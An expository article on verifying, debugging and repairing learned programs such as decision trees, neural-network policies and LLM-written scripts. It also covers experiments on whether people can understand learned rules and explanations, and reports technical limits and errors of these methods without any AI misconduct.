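The toy version of Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, which makes the physics simple enough to write as constraints. Z3, a widely used solver, has to handle up to 40 steps of play, so the encoding has separate variables for the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position at each step. The constraints define each step's values from those of the step before and the action the tree outputs.

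Bastani and colleagues proved that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies again each time the ball returns, so the ball never gets past the paddle, however long the game lasts. They also had to assume a minimum vertical speed, because a ball with almost none could take any number of steps to return.

The tree had earned a perfect score over 50 games, but Z3 found a state in which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to select a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also fixed the problem, by changing the game instead of the tree. The original network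 did not fail on this counterexample, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed on others.

The other proofs are narrow. The first CartPole proof covers only ten steps, a twentieth of a full run, and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation. To get a stable controller, the researchers had to retrain the tree on a different expert, one from control theory with its own stability guarantees.

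For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of the game's physics, so they could not prove that the tree wins and measured its robustness instead. Each question in the tree compares one input with a threshold, so the inputs that lead to a given leaf form a box. The method finds the nearest box with a different action and measures the distance to it, which is how far the inputs can move before the decision might change. Computing this distance for the much larger tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

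They then ran Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, on a neural network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Kohler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this comparison, because the tools for verifying trees and networks are very different software. The policies also differed, since the network was not the one VIPER had imitated. Kohler and colleagues have since tested the verification of several kinds of policy themselves.

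### Verifying neural networks

Network verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The basic difficulty is the number of possible cases. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU therefore creates two cases, and 300 of them create up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

Current tools avoid most of these cases by calculating limits on what each neuron can output. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), another computes b = max(0, −x), and the output is a + b. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their limits gives 2, which is too loose to prove the property. A verifier can split the problem at x = 0. On each side, one neuron is always zero, so the output can't exceed 1. This approach, called branch and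 bound, keeps splitting until every piece is proved or yields a counterexample.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When x is between −1 and 1, a is never above (x + 1)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property in one step. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools are converging on linear bounds of this kind, combined with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

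One of the competition's test sets comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The original attempts to verify its properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems across the main test sets, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

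The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard they are to verify. The properties for the largest, an image classifier, concern small changes to particular photographs, not whether it recognises objects correctly in general. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Qwen3-32B, a language model, has about 230 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks.

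Small neural network controllers can now be verified, as programs can. One test set covers nine control tasks with two to six inputs, where safety properties must hold in every state within the permitted limits. In another, a set of linear formulas approximates a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and the verifier must show that the network stays within a fixed margin of the formulas. Such a proof could address the worry about unfaithful explanations, since it limits how far the formulas can be from the network on every input in the range.

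Verifiers can also be wrong. Three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, though 55 of those came from a tool that samples inputs and doesn't prove its answers. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded the network's arithmetic differently.

### When the program's advantage disappears

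A small program is easier to check because it has few cases. The toy Pong tree has 16 leaves, so it has at most 16 cases to check at each step of play. Rounding is also less of a problem for the tree, because comparing an input with a threshold involves no arithmetic that could round. The Mountain Car policy's formulas do involve rounding, so a solver that treats numbers as exact could prove something about them that fails on a computer when two scores are almost tied.

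A reader can sometimes prove a property of a learned program just by reading it. Hu and colleagues present their scheduling programs as easier for people to verify, and the example with three rules of thumb shows why. In its first condition, the share of available operations has a weight of +1.20. If that share rises while the other measurements stay the same, the condition can become true but never false, so the program can switch to "most work remaining" but not away from it. VNN-COMP includes the same kind of property for a neural network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components, but checking it for that network requires a verifier.

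Loops remove much of this advantage. A solver can copy a loop's body once for each repetition, but only up to a fixed number of repetitions. To cover any number, somebody usually has to find an invariant, such as the fact that the ball always returns to the top half of the screen. Users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, often have to supply such facts themselves, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The same page gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as its code.

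Size has a similar effect. On the harder tasks in EvoPolicyGym, GPT-5.5's policies averaged 68 branches and 13 loops. Sixty-eight independent branches would allow about 3 × 10²⁰ paths, even without the loops. Lee and colleagues found that a Transformer Program, which has no such loops, can still be too hard for a solver to handle at eight tokens. When a program calls a neural network, the verifier must either analyse the network too or assume that it could return anything.

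Agents also tend to write policies in Python, while the main competition for automatic software verifiers concentrates on C and Java, judging by the title of its latest report, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026). A Python policy would need to be translated before these verifiers could check it, and the proof would then depend on the translation being accurate.

### Correct proofs that nobody has read

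Language models have begun to change how much work verification takes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that they are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can then try again.

The largest example so far concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. It turned these tests into formal statements and proved them for the compiled code.

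This choice of property avoids most of the oracle problem, because a tester can know that a library shouldn't crash without knowing its correct output. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one of the bugs found was in an image decoder, and triggering it required about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzz test could easily run for years without producing such an input.

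According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could return the wrong answer every time and still pass, as long as it didn't crash or fail one of its own internal checks.

No person is going to read these proofs. Smith (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A separate program, Rocq, checked them.

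The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is an even clearer example of checking something without reading it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. The kernel has had bugs, so programmers have written independent versions in other languages, since these are unlikely to share the same bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers used on this proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

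The day after the release, Lean's community certified the proof as correct. Mathematician Alex Kontorovich thought that a proof that passed the computer's check would very probably satisfy him too, but said he did not understand this one yet, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

Length alone doesn't prevent understanding. Two months earlier, Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, as TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes. Nobody is likely to read those lines either, but mathematicians have had Andrew Wiles's 129-page version since 1995. Learned programs may also have a version people can follow, or they may lack one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024)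 points out that one can always extract the rules behind a VIPER tree's decision, but that people can't work through deep trees by hand. A solver can still verify those trees.

People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. The Lean community certified the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof, which was feasible because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. Software rarely has such a statement. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and that even verified software may behave in ways its designers did not anticipate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification and assumptions.

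The repaired cruise control, for example, provably obeys the two-second rule, but it brakes at a gap of 55 metres and a speed of 16, where the rule would let it accelerate. The proof does not explain why it brakes there, so a driver who wants to know the reason needs somebody to read the program.

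## Can errors be fixed by editing the program?

A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but somebody still has to repair it. In ordinary software, a programmer can often do this by changing a line or two. The Mountain Car policy couldn't be repaired this way because each constant affected every state. Some learned programs can, and the oldest method for finding the line to change comes from a system that learned programs by debugging them.

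### Finding the false clause

Ehud Shapiro set out algorithmic program debugging in a Yale dissertation in 1982. The method starts from a wrong answer and asks a person whether the intermediate results behind it are right. Shapiro applied it to logic programs, whose rules are known as clauses. Drabent (2020), in *The Prolog Debugger and Declarative Programming. Examples*, works through a faulty sorting program adapted from Shapiro's book. With the names changed, it looks like this:

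```
sort([First|Rest], Sorted) :- sort(Rest, Part), insert(First, Part, Sorted).
sort([], []).

insert(X, [], [X]).
insert(X, [Y|Rest], [X,Y|Rest]) :- X =< Y.
insert(X, [Y|Rest], [Y|New])    :- Y > X, insert(X, Rest, New).
```

`[Y|Rest]` means a list that starts with Y. The program sorts everything after the first item and then inserts that item where it belongs. Given 2, 1, 3, it returns 2, 3, 1. The debugger follows the mistake down through these questions:

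| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does sorting 1, 3 give 3, 1? | No |
| Does sorting 3 give 3? | Yes |
| Does inserting 1 into the list 3 give 3, 1? | No |
| Is 3 greater than 1? | Yes |
| Does inserting 1 into an empty list give 1? | Yes |

The last clause used the two true facts at the bottom of the table to conclude, wrongly, that inserting 1 into the list `[3]` gives `[3, 1]`. A clause that leads from true facts to a false conclusion must be false. Here the comparison is reversed, and changing `Y > X` to `X > Y` repairs the program.

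The person has to answer carefully. The program also inserted 2 into the unsorted list 3, 1 and got 2, 3, 1. Drabent accepts that step because `insert` only has to work on sorted lists. Someone who rejected it because the result is out of order would send the search to the fourth clause, even though that clause is correct.

A program can also fail to produce an answer it should. Drabent's second example has no clause for inserting into an empty list, so it can't sort 3, 2, 1. The debugger traces the failure to `insert`, but the programmer has to work out what the missing clause should be.

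Shapiro's Model Inference System used this kind of debugging to learn programs. Shapiro (1981), in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, modelled the system on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. The system starts with a program so general that it can prove anything. When the program proves a false statement, the system finds a false clause and deletes it. When the program can't prove a true statement, the system adds a more specific version of a clause it deleted earlier.

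Repairs stay local here because each clause is true or false by itself. In a program without negation, deleting a clause can lose correct answers but never create wrong ones, while adding a clause can create wrong answers but never lose correct ones. A programmer therefore knows what kind of regression to look for after each edit.

Later systems for inductive logic programming use failures to narrow the search. Morel and Cropper (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures*, give the example of learning to remove the last item from a list. One candidate program first requires the list to be empty, so it fails on the list 1, 2. Their system traces the failure to that condition and rules out every program that only adds conditions to it. This can make learning much faster, but the system replaces the faulty program instead of repairing it.

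Shapiro's method requires someone who knows what the intermediate results should be. In the learned definition of "grandparent", a person can judge the results of `inv1` only after working out that it means "parent". In the Mountain Car policy, nobody can say whether 0.245 is the right value for the left score.

### Editing by hand

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes hand edits to decision trees that its method had distilled from neural networks and written out as Python. One tree plays *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. The game gives no reward for each diver collected, but it does reward killing enemies, so neither the network nor the tree learned to bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program:

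`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

After the edit, the share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The edit bypasses the learned tree without changing it. While the condition holds, the submarine only moves up, even if the tree would have steered it away from an enemy. The same line of code would also work with a neural network in place of the tree.

The other edit changed a learned rule. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated. One of the six tests in the learned program used the opponent's height instead of the ball's, so the program performed worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` prevented this drop without harming play in the original game. Earlier researchers had fixed this problem by retraining a network with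 the opponent hidden.

This repair worked because the ball's height and the opponent's height are nearly interchangeable in the original game, so the edit changes little except in the situations that exposed the fault. A programmer could try something similar with a network that receives object positions, by giving it the ball's height in place of the opponent's. The readable code mainly helped diagnose the fault, because a reader could see that the program was using the wrong object.

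### Letting a solver choose the numbers

When the fault is in a program's numbers, a solver can search for better ones. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) does this for robots controlled by state machines, which switch between behaviours such as "go to the ball" and "kick" when certain conditions hold. People wrote these programs, but the thresholds in the conditions are hard to get right, and values that work in simulation often fail on a real robot.

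The user looks through a recording and marks a moment when the robot should have switched actions. In one example, a football robot kept approaching the ball when it should have kicked. Three of the four conditions for a kick held. The fourth required the ball's sideways distance to be less than half of a setting called `maxDist`. The distance was 40 and `maxDist` was 80, so the two values were equal and the robot did not kick.

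The method puts the recorded values into the program's conditions and treats the settings as unknowns. The solver then minimises

Σ wᵢ + Σ |δⱼ|.

Here δⱼ is the change to setting j. The penalty wᵢ is zero if the new settings satisfy the user's correction i, and a fixed positive number otherwise, so the solver can reject a correction that conflicts with the others. In this case the solver raised `maxDist` to 80.5.

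A person might have changed a different setting. The factor of one half is the sine of a viewing angle, and the solver can't change the angle because it can't handle the sine of an unknown. `maxDist` also limits how far away the ball can be, so the edit slightly loosens that limit too.

Even so, a few corrections were enough to improve three robot programs greatly in simulation:

| Program | Corrections | Success before | After 30 minutes of tuning by an expert | After the solver's repair |
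|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, which shoots at the goal | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflector, which redirects passes | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docker, which parks at a charging station | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On a real robot, the attacker's success rate was about 25% with the settings from simulation. It rose to 73% after three corrections and to about 86% after two more. A more complex attacker that the team had tuned for the RoboCup 2017 competition succeeded about 76% of the time. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020) extends the method to other domains, including autonomous driving, and reports that the repairs do not harm performance in general.

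The same idea partly fixes the Mountain Car policy, because a solver can change any of the nine numbers and has to account for all five tests together. Lowering the position weight in the left score from 0.969 to 0.66 makes all five pass. The policy is still wrong, though. At position −0.5, it now pushes left when the car is drifting left at 0.005, but still pushes right when the car is drifting left at 0.004.

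Holtz and colleagues assume that the program's structure is right and only its settings are wrong. The Mountain Car policy fits that assumption poorly because its formulas contain position terms that the required rule doesn't need.

### Rewriting the code with a language model

A language model can change a program's structure as well as its numbers. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to repair scripts for repetitive computer tasks. An agent attempts a task once, and a converter turns its actions into a script that calls neural networks only for jobs such as finding a button on the screen. If the script fails, the agent takes over from that point. A coding model then rewrites the whole script, using the error log and a summary of what the agent did after taking over.

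In one task, the user wanted a blue background on every slide of a presentation. The script used a keyboard shortcut to select all the slides, but the shortcut had no effect, so only the first slide turned blue. The repaired script edited the presentation file directly and succeeded in all three runs.

Suh and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which a script succeeded all three times. This rate was 3 to 33 percentage points higher for repaired scripts than for scripts built without repair, depending on the tasks and the language model. With Claude Opus 5 on scientific software, the rate rose from 9.5% to 42.6%.

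The repair system had no access to the benchmark's own checks, so it faced the oracle problem and relied on AI judges. The judges rejected 69% to 94% of the unreliable final scripts but accepted only 11% to 40% of the reliable ones. Suh and colleagues say this caution made the scripts more expensive to build but not less reliable. In a small comparison with human labels, the judge that looks for the first wrong step found it in nine of the ten cases where the failure was visible on screen and in none of the six where it was not.

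Longer scripts were harder to get right. On tasks that take skilled people more than an hour on average, the scripts averaged 970 lines. They succeeded in all three attempts on 17% of these tasks, compared with 22% for an agent that worked out every step from scratch. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost when the converter turns a long recording into a script.

#### Fitting the tests

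A model that revises code until it passes the tests may produce a program that works only on those tests. *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) measured this by asking Claude to reconstruct the programs of industrial controllers from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Claude could request up to three checks of its program, each of which returned examples of where the program's output differed from the recording.

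Of the 47 programs, 43 ended up matching the recording exactly. On new random inputs, the programs agreed with the originals 94% of the time on average. On inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, agreement fell to 83%, and one program that generates pulses dropped from 100% to 13%. Most of the errors were in branches the recording had never exercised. In an earlier trial, the recording showed only that a timer lasted at least a certain time, so the model guessed one second when the correct value was one and a half.

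Programs that language models improve through repeated scoring have a similar weakness, because a program tuned on one kind of problem will specialise in it. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) therefore used 6,064 problems from 12 datasets to test five of these programs on bin packing, in which the aim is to fit items into as few containers as possible. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that benchmarking has shown that such programs generalise poorly to other kinds of problem.

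A repair can also introduce a new bug that the tests miss. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes such a bug in ordinary software that reads messages from tracking devices. The correct fix was to check, in one place, that enough data remained before reading a status code. A language model added six checks instead. If a message ended early, one of these checks made the program leave the time unread without moving past it, so the program then read part of the time as the status code. All the tests passed because none used a message that ended at that point.

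More detailed debugging information helps only in some cases. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) gave language models records of how their failed programs ran. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, these records cut the share of attempts that resubmitted identical code from 28% to 8%, and some of the resulting edits fixed programs that fresh attempts did not. But when the model couldn't see the failed test, repairing the old program worked no better than writing a new one.

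### Why patches often fail

Even in short code, a fault may be spread across parts that seem to fit together. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing*, gave five developers a C++ program that GPT-3.5 had translated from Python. The Python program puts a marker between every two characters of a text and later skips the markers, but the translation did neither. One developer noticed both differences but thought they were deliberate, because a program that adds no markers doesn't need to skip them. None of the five fixed the program within 30 minutes, although it had fewer than 50 lines.

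Learning procedures create dependencies like this throughout a program. VIPER, for example, chooses the lower questions in a decision tree using only the training states that reach them. If a programmer changes a threshold near the top, some states will reach questions that VIPER did not fit to states like them. The cruise control was easier to repair because each of its branches made sense by itself and the two-second rule defined the right answer.

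The final classifier in a Transformer Program combines the outputs of the whole program, so tracing an error to it is not much help. Shapiro's method would correctly trace the error there if every intermediate result in the frequency-ranking program were correct, as the count of 4s was.

A successful edit can also disappear the next time somebody trains the program. The new line in the *Seaquest* tree doesn't change the game's reward or the network that the tree imitates, so distilling the tree again would probably bring the fault back. To keep the fix, the programmer has to change the reward or the data, or put the line in a separate file that runs before the learned program. Systems that rewrite the whole script at every round can lose edits too, since the language model may drop a line that a person added.

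### Changing the data and learning again

Lee and colleagues avoided these problems in the histogram program by adding training examples and retraining it. Chang and Khan also added data for the 31 controller programs that had failed on rare behaviour. They had new agents write the programs again using the original recording and one more that triggered such behaviour. On a further set of rare inputs, average agreement with the originals rose from 80% to 98%. Twenty-nine programs improved, one stayed the same and one got worse.

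The new programs also followed written rules better. For 30 of the original programs, the developers had specified 275 properties, most of them about safety. The first reconstructions satisfied 250 of these, the second satisfied 271, and the original programs satisfied 273.

More data helped only because the language model could turn it into suitable code. Chang and Khan also tried a conventional method that learns a state machine. It matched 97% of the original recordings but only 40% of new random inputs, and the extra recording raised its agreement on rare inputs only from 34% to 44%. The method cannot represent a timer directly, so it needs 30 states to count three seconds in tenths of a second, whereas the language model can write a timer in one line.

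Relearning has drawbacks too. It may change correct parts of the program, as when extra examples made the sorting programs worse. It also produces new code, so anyone who understood the old program has to read the new one.

### Repairing a neural network

Engineers usually repair a neural network by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the right behaviour. Another approach, model editing, calculates a small change to selected weights that should correct one fact or behaviour. Both can have side effects because the same weights help process many inputs.

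For a single formula that multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, we can calculate the side effect. Suppose an engineer wants to raise the output for input x by d and makes the smallest change to the weights that will do it, as measured by the sum of squares. The output for another input y then changes by

d × (x·y) / (x·x),

where x·y means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

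The left score in Mountain Car is a formula of this kind if we treat its constant as the weight of a third input that always equals 1. The failing state is then (−0.5, −0.005, 1), and the state at position −0.3 that the first repair broke is (−0.3, 0.004, 1). The fraction is 0.92, so 92% of any such correction made for the first state carries over to the second. A network's layers work with much longer lists of numbers, and the lists for unrelated inputs may have little in common, so editing a large network can sometimes have a more local effect than editing a three-line program. But it is hard to tell from the weights which other inputs an edit will affect.

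*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) reports a side effect of this kind. A language model wrote the weights of small neural policies directly and then repaired them using a dataset of the best actions. In one run, the repair raised the policy's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate a requirement to keep some fuel in reserve. The engineers found the violation without reading the weights, by checking the requirement again after the repair with a model checker, which calculates how likely a policy is to meet a requirement. A second repair guided by the checker's result fixed it. This is limited evidence about how often repairs cause harm, because 23 of the 24 policies already met their requirements when the language model first wrote them.

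## Do people understand learned programs?

The people who repaired learned programs by hand had often built the systems that produced them, so they knew what each input meant and what the code should do. Most readers would lack that knowledge. Several research groups have run experiments to test how much such readers understand.

The usual standard for these experiments comes from Donald Michie, an early machine learning researcher, who described three grades of learning system in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules or code. An ultra-strong learner can also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who have only studied the same data. Any system that learns useful programs is a strong learner, even if nobody can follow the programs, but only an experiment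 can show that it is ultra-strong.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, wrote that nobody had yet documented an attempt to apply Michie's highest standard. They based their test on school reading comprehension exercises. A person studies a program briefly and then answers questions about new cases. The program's comprehensibility for a group is the group's average accuracy on those questions.

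### Applying a rule

The participants in their main experiment were 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog. The task was the grandparent problem, disguised by replacing the people in the family tree with substances in a made-up chemistry and calling the relation to learn "exothermic" instead of "grandparent". Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned four rules that define the relation.

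Muggleton and colleagues first asked 22 of the students to work out the definition from the examples Metagol had used. Thirteen tried to write it down and one succeeded. The students then took a seven-question test, read Metagol's rules, and took an equivalent test. Among the 21 students who had not found the definition, the average score rose from 1.76 to 5.24.

Some of that rise could come from practice, since the same students took both tests. The other 21 students help to check this, because they did an unrelated task first and then saw the rules without trying to find them. They averaged 4.33, still far above 1.76. However, the starting score is suspiciously low, because guessing on the five yes-or-no questions out of seven would give about 2.5 correct answers. Many students may have answered "don't know" or given up, in which case part of the improvement came from being more willing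 to answer.

Even with that allowance, this is good evidence that people can use a learned program they could not have written from the same data. But the program was only four lines long, and the readers knew the language. The test also measured something close to simulatability, because a student could answer correctly by following the rules without knowing what they were for.

### Recognising what a program means

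An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that those two abilities can differ widely. Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students four short Prolog programs about family relations. Each program defined a relation called only `p`. The students had to answer seven questions about each relation and suggest a meaningful name for it.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Average score if they named it correctly | Average score if they named it wrongly |
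|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

In the first three rows, students who got the name wrong still answered at least five of the seven questions correctly on average. Many of them chose a name that was too specific, such as "grandfather" for grandparent. They could run the program in their heads but had misunderstood what it defined. Somebody debugging a program also needs to understand what it defines, because a program that correctly calculates the wrong thing still has a bug.

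Program length was a poor guide to difficulty. One version of the ancestor program has only four rules. Two define a helper relation, `p1`, which means "parent". The third makes every parent an ancestor, and the fourth makes every parent of an ancestor an ancestor too. The fourth rule is recursive: it defines the ancestor relation, `p`, in terms of itself. To follow it, a reader has to imagine applying it repeatedly up the family tree. The great-grandparent program has eight rules when written without the helper, yet students found it much easier. Tiredness may explain part of the difference, since everybody saw the ancestor program last.

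The helper relation shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three. Surprisingly, this helped students understand the program only slightly, and only when they had to work with meaningless names throughout and had not yet thought about what the program might mean. Programs were easier to understand with familiar names such as `father` than with `q1` and `q2`.

Students who named the program correctly scored higher, but asking students to think of a name before they answered the questions made no difference. Muggleton and colleagues point out that students who could already work through the program may have found it easier to name.

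The way a program arranges its rules also affects how well people understand it. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision lists with decision sets. In a decision list, each rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed, as in a chain of `elif` statements, while each rule in a decision set applies independently. People given decision sets were three times as accurate as those given decision lists when describing in writing which cases belonged to a class, and they wrote less and finished sooner. Many of the learned programs described so far, including the factory scheduler and Rudin's rule list for predicting arrests, are decision lists.

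### Explanations that made people worse

Knowing a rule should help most in tasks that require planning ahead. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested this with noughts and crosses. Most adults already play it well, so the researchers disguised it as the Island Game. The nine squares became territories on three islands, and each territory was marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the eight lines of the original game but are much harder to see.

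A learning system called MIPlain produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules count "pairs", where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain's rule for winning in two moves, written with the relations `move` and `number_of_pairs`, is to make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you complete the other on your next turn. To win in three moves, you first make a single pair that your opponent has to block, chosen so that you can then create two pairs at once.

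Ai and colleagues turned MIPlain's code into explanations made of short texts and pictures of board positions, adjusting the wording by hand. Participants never saw the code itself. They all learned what a pair was, answered 15 test questions, trained on nine positions, and answered 15 more questions. During training, they all found out which of two moves was correct, but only one group also got the explanations.

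Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The analysis covers the 58 whose scores before training were close to the average, 29 in the group given explanations and 29 in the group without them. The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. For two-move wins, the explanation group did better than the other group after training (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). For three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the explanation group's performance fell after training (p = 0.005).

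The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Multiplying each p-value by three, a common correction for making three comparisons, gives 0.084 for the benefit and 0.015 for the harm, so only the harm is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Ai and colleagues had also run three earlier trials using ordinary noughts and crosses, with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. They thought the adults already knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the children. A further trial of the Island Game with students had only nine people in its main analysis, two of whom learned without explanations.

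Some participants also had to describe the strategy behind their moves. None of their 86 answers about three-move wins counted as high quality, which required mentioning every part of the rule in the right order. So the explanations may have hurt because people remembered part of a rule that works only as a whole. For instance, making a pair is useless if the forced reply leaves you with no way to make two more.

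#### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues propose that a learned program helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which has two limits.

One limit concerns learning the program. They assume that people learn rules by searching through possible ones, as their software does. Suppose there are m templates for rules, each with at most j conditions, and p relations that can fill the gaps. A rule then involves choosing a template and filling 1 + j places, one for its conclusion and j for its conditions, which gives m × p^(1+j) possibilities. If a group of people can take in at most n rules, the largest space they can search is

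B = m^n × p^((1+j)n).

They predict that a program from a larger space will do harm. The Island Game has four templates with at most two conditions each, and two relations, `move` and `number_of_pairs`. From the written answers, they estimate that the online participants could take in two rules and the students four. For four rules, the bound is 4⁴ × 2¹², or about a million programs.

| Number of rules | What it represents | Size of the space |
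|---|---|---|
| 2 | Estimated limit of the online participants | 1,024 |
| 4 | Estimated limit of the students | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | The program for three-move wins | about 34 billion |

The other limit concerns the number of symbols a person must keep in mind while applying the program. A board takes 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. Making a move takes 34, with 12 for the question "what can follow this board?", 21 for an answer that contains both boards, and 1 for noting that it worked. A program doesn't help if applying it takes as many symbols as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. This would explain the result for one-move wins, where the learned rule is only to make a move that wins. The two-move rule does save effort, because people count pairs instead of checking every possible reply.

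The idea is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of the formula. Each extra rule multiplies the size of the space by 32, so within this game the bound only limits the number of rules. Ai and colleagues also estimated the bound from the same results it is meant to explain. A stronger test would estimate the bound from one game and use it to predict which explanations would be harmful in another.

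### Teaching the parts first

Teaching a program in stages may help if people can take in only a few rules at a time. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a method that repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance to compare two at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on a learned program.

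The analysis covers the 79 of 124 online participants who scored near the average on a reasoning test. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). This fits the theory, because the learning system needs three rules for sorting if it has already learned to merge and five if it hasn't. But the order of the tests may be a simpler explanation. Everybody took the sorting test last, so people who had learned merging first came to it straight from practising sorting, while the others had spent time on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are difficult to rule out.

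The explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting, but they may have changed how people sorted. Among the 20 participants who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled quicksort, an efficient sorting method, rose from 7 during training to 13 in the test. It is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed, because participants without them also changed their methods, and Ai and colleagues looked for several changes but report only the most distinct one in each group.

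### Explanations written by language models

People had to write or adjust the explanations in these experiments by hand, which would be impractical for every new program. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. The learned programs described how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result rules out half of them. With eight possible faults, an even split gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits.

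In their system, some language models described what the code did, another combined the descriptions into an explanation, and others graded the results. The graders preferred these explanations to the handwritten ones researchers had used in the Island Game and sorting experiments. But for one of the three teaching tasks, people who checked the top-scoring explanations had to reject some as inaccurate for ignoring the circuit's structure.

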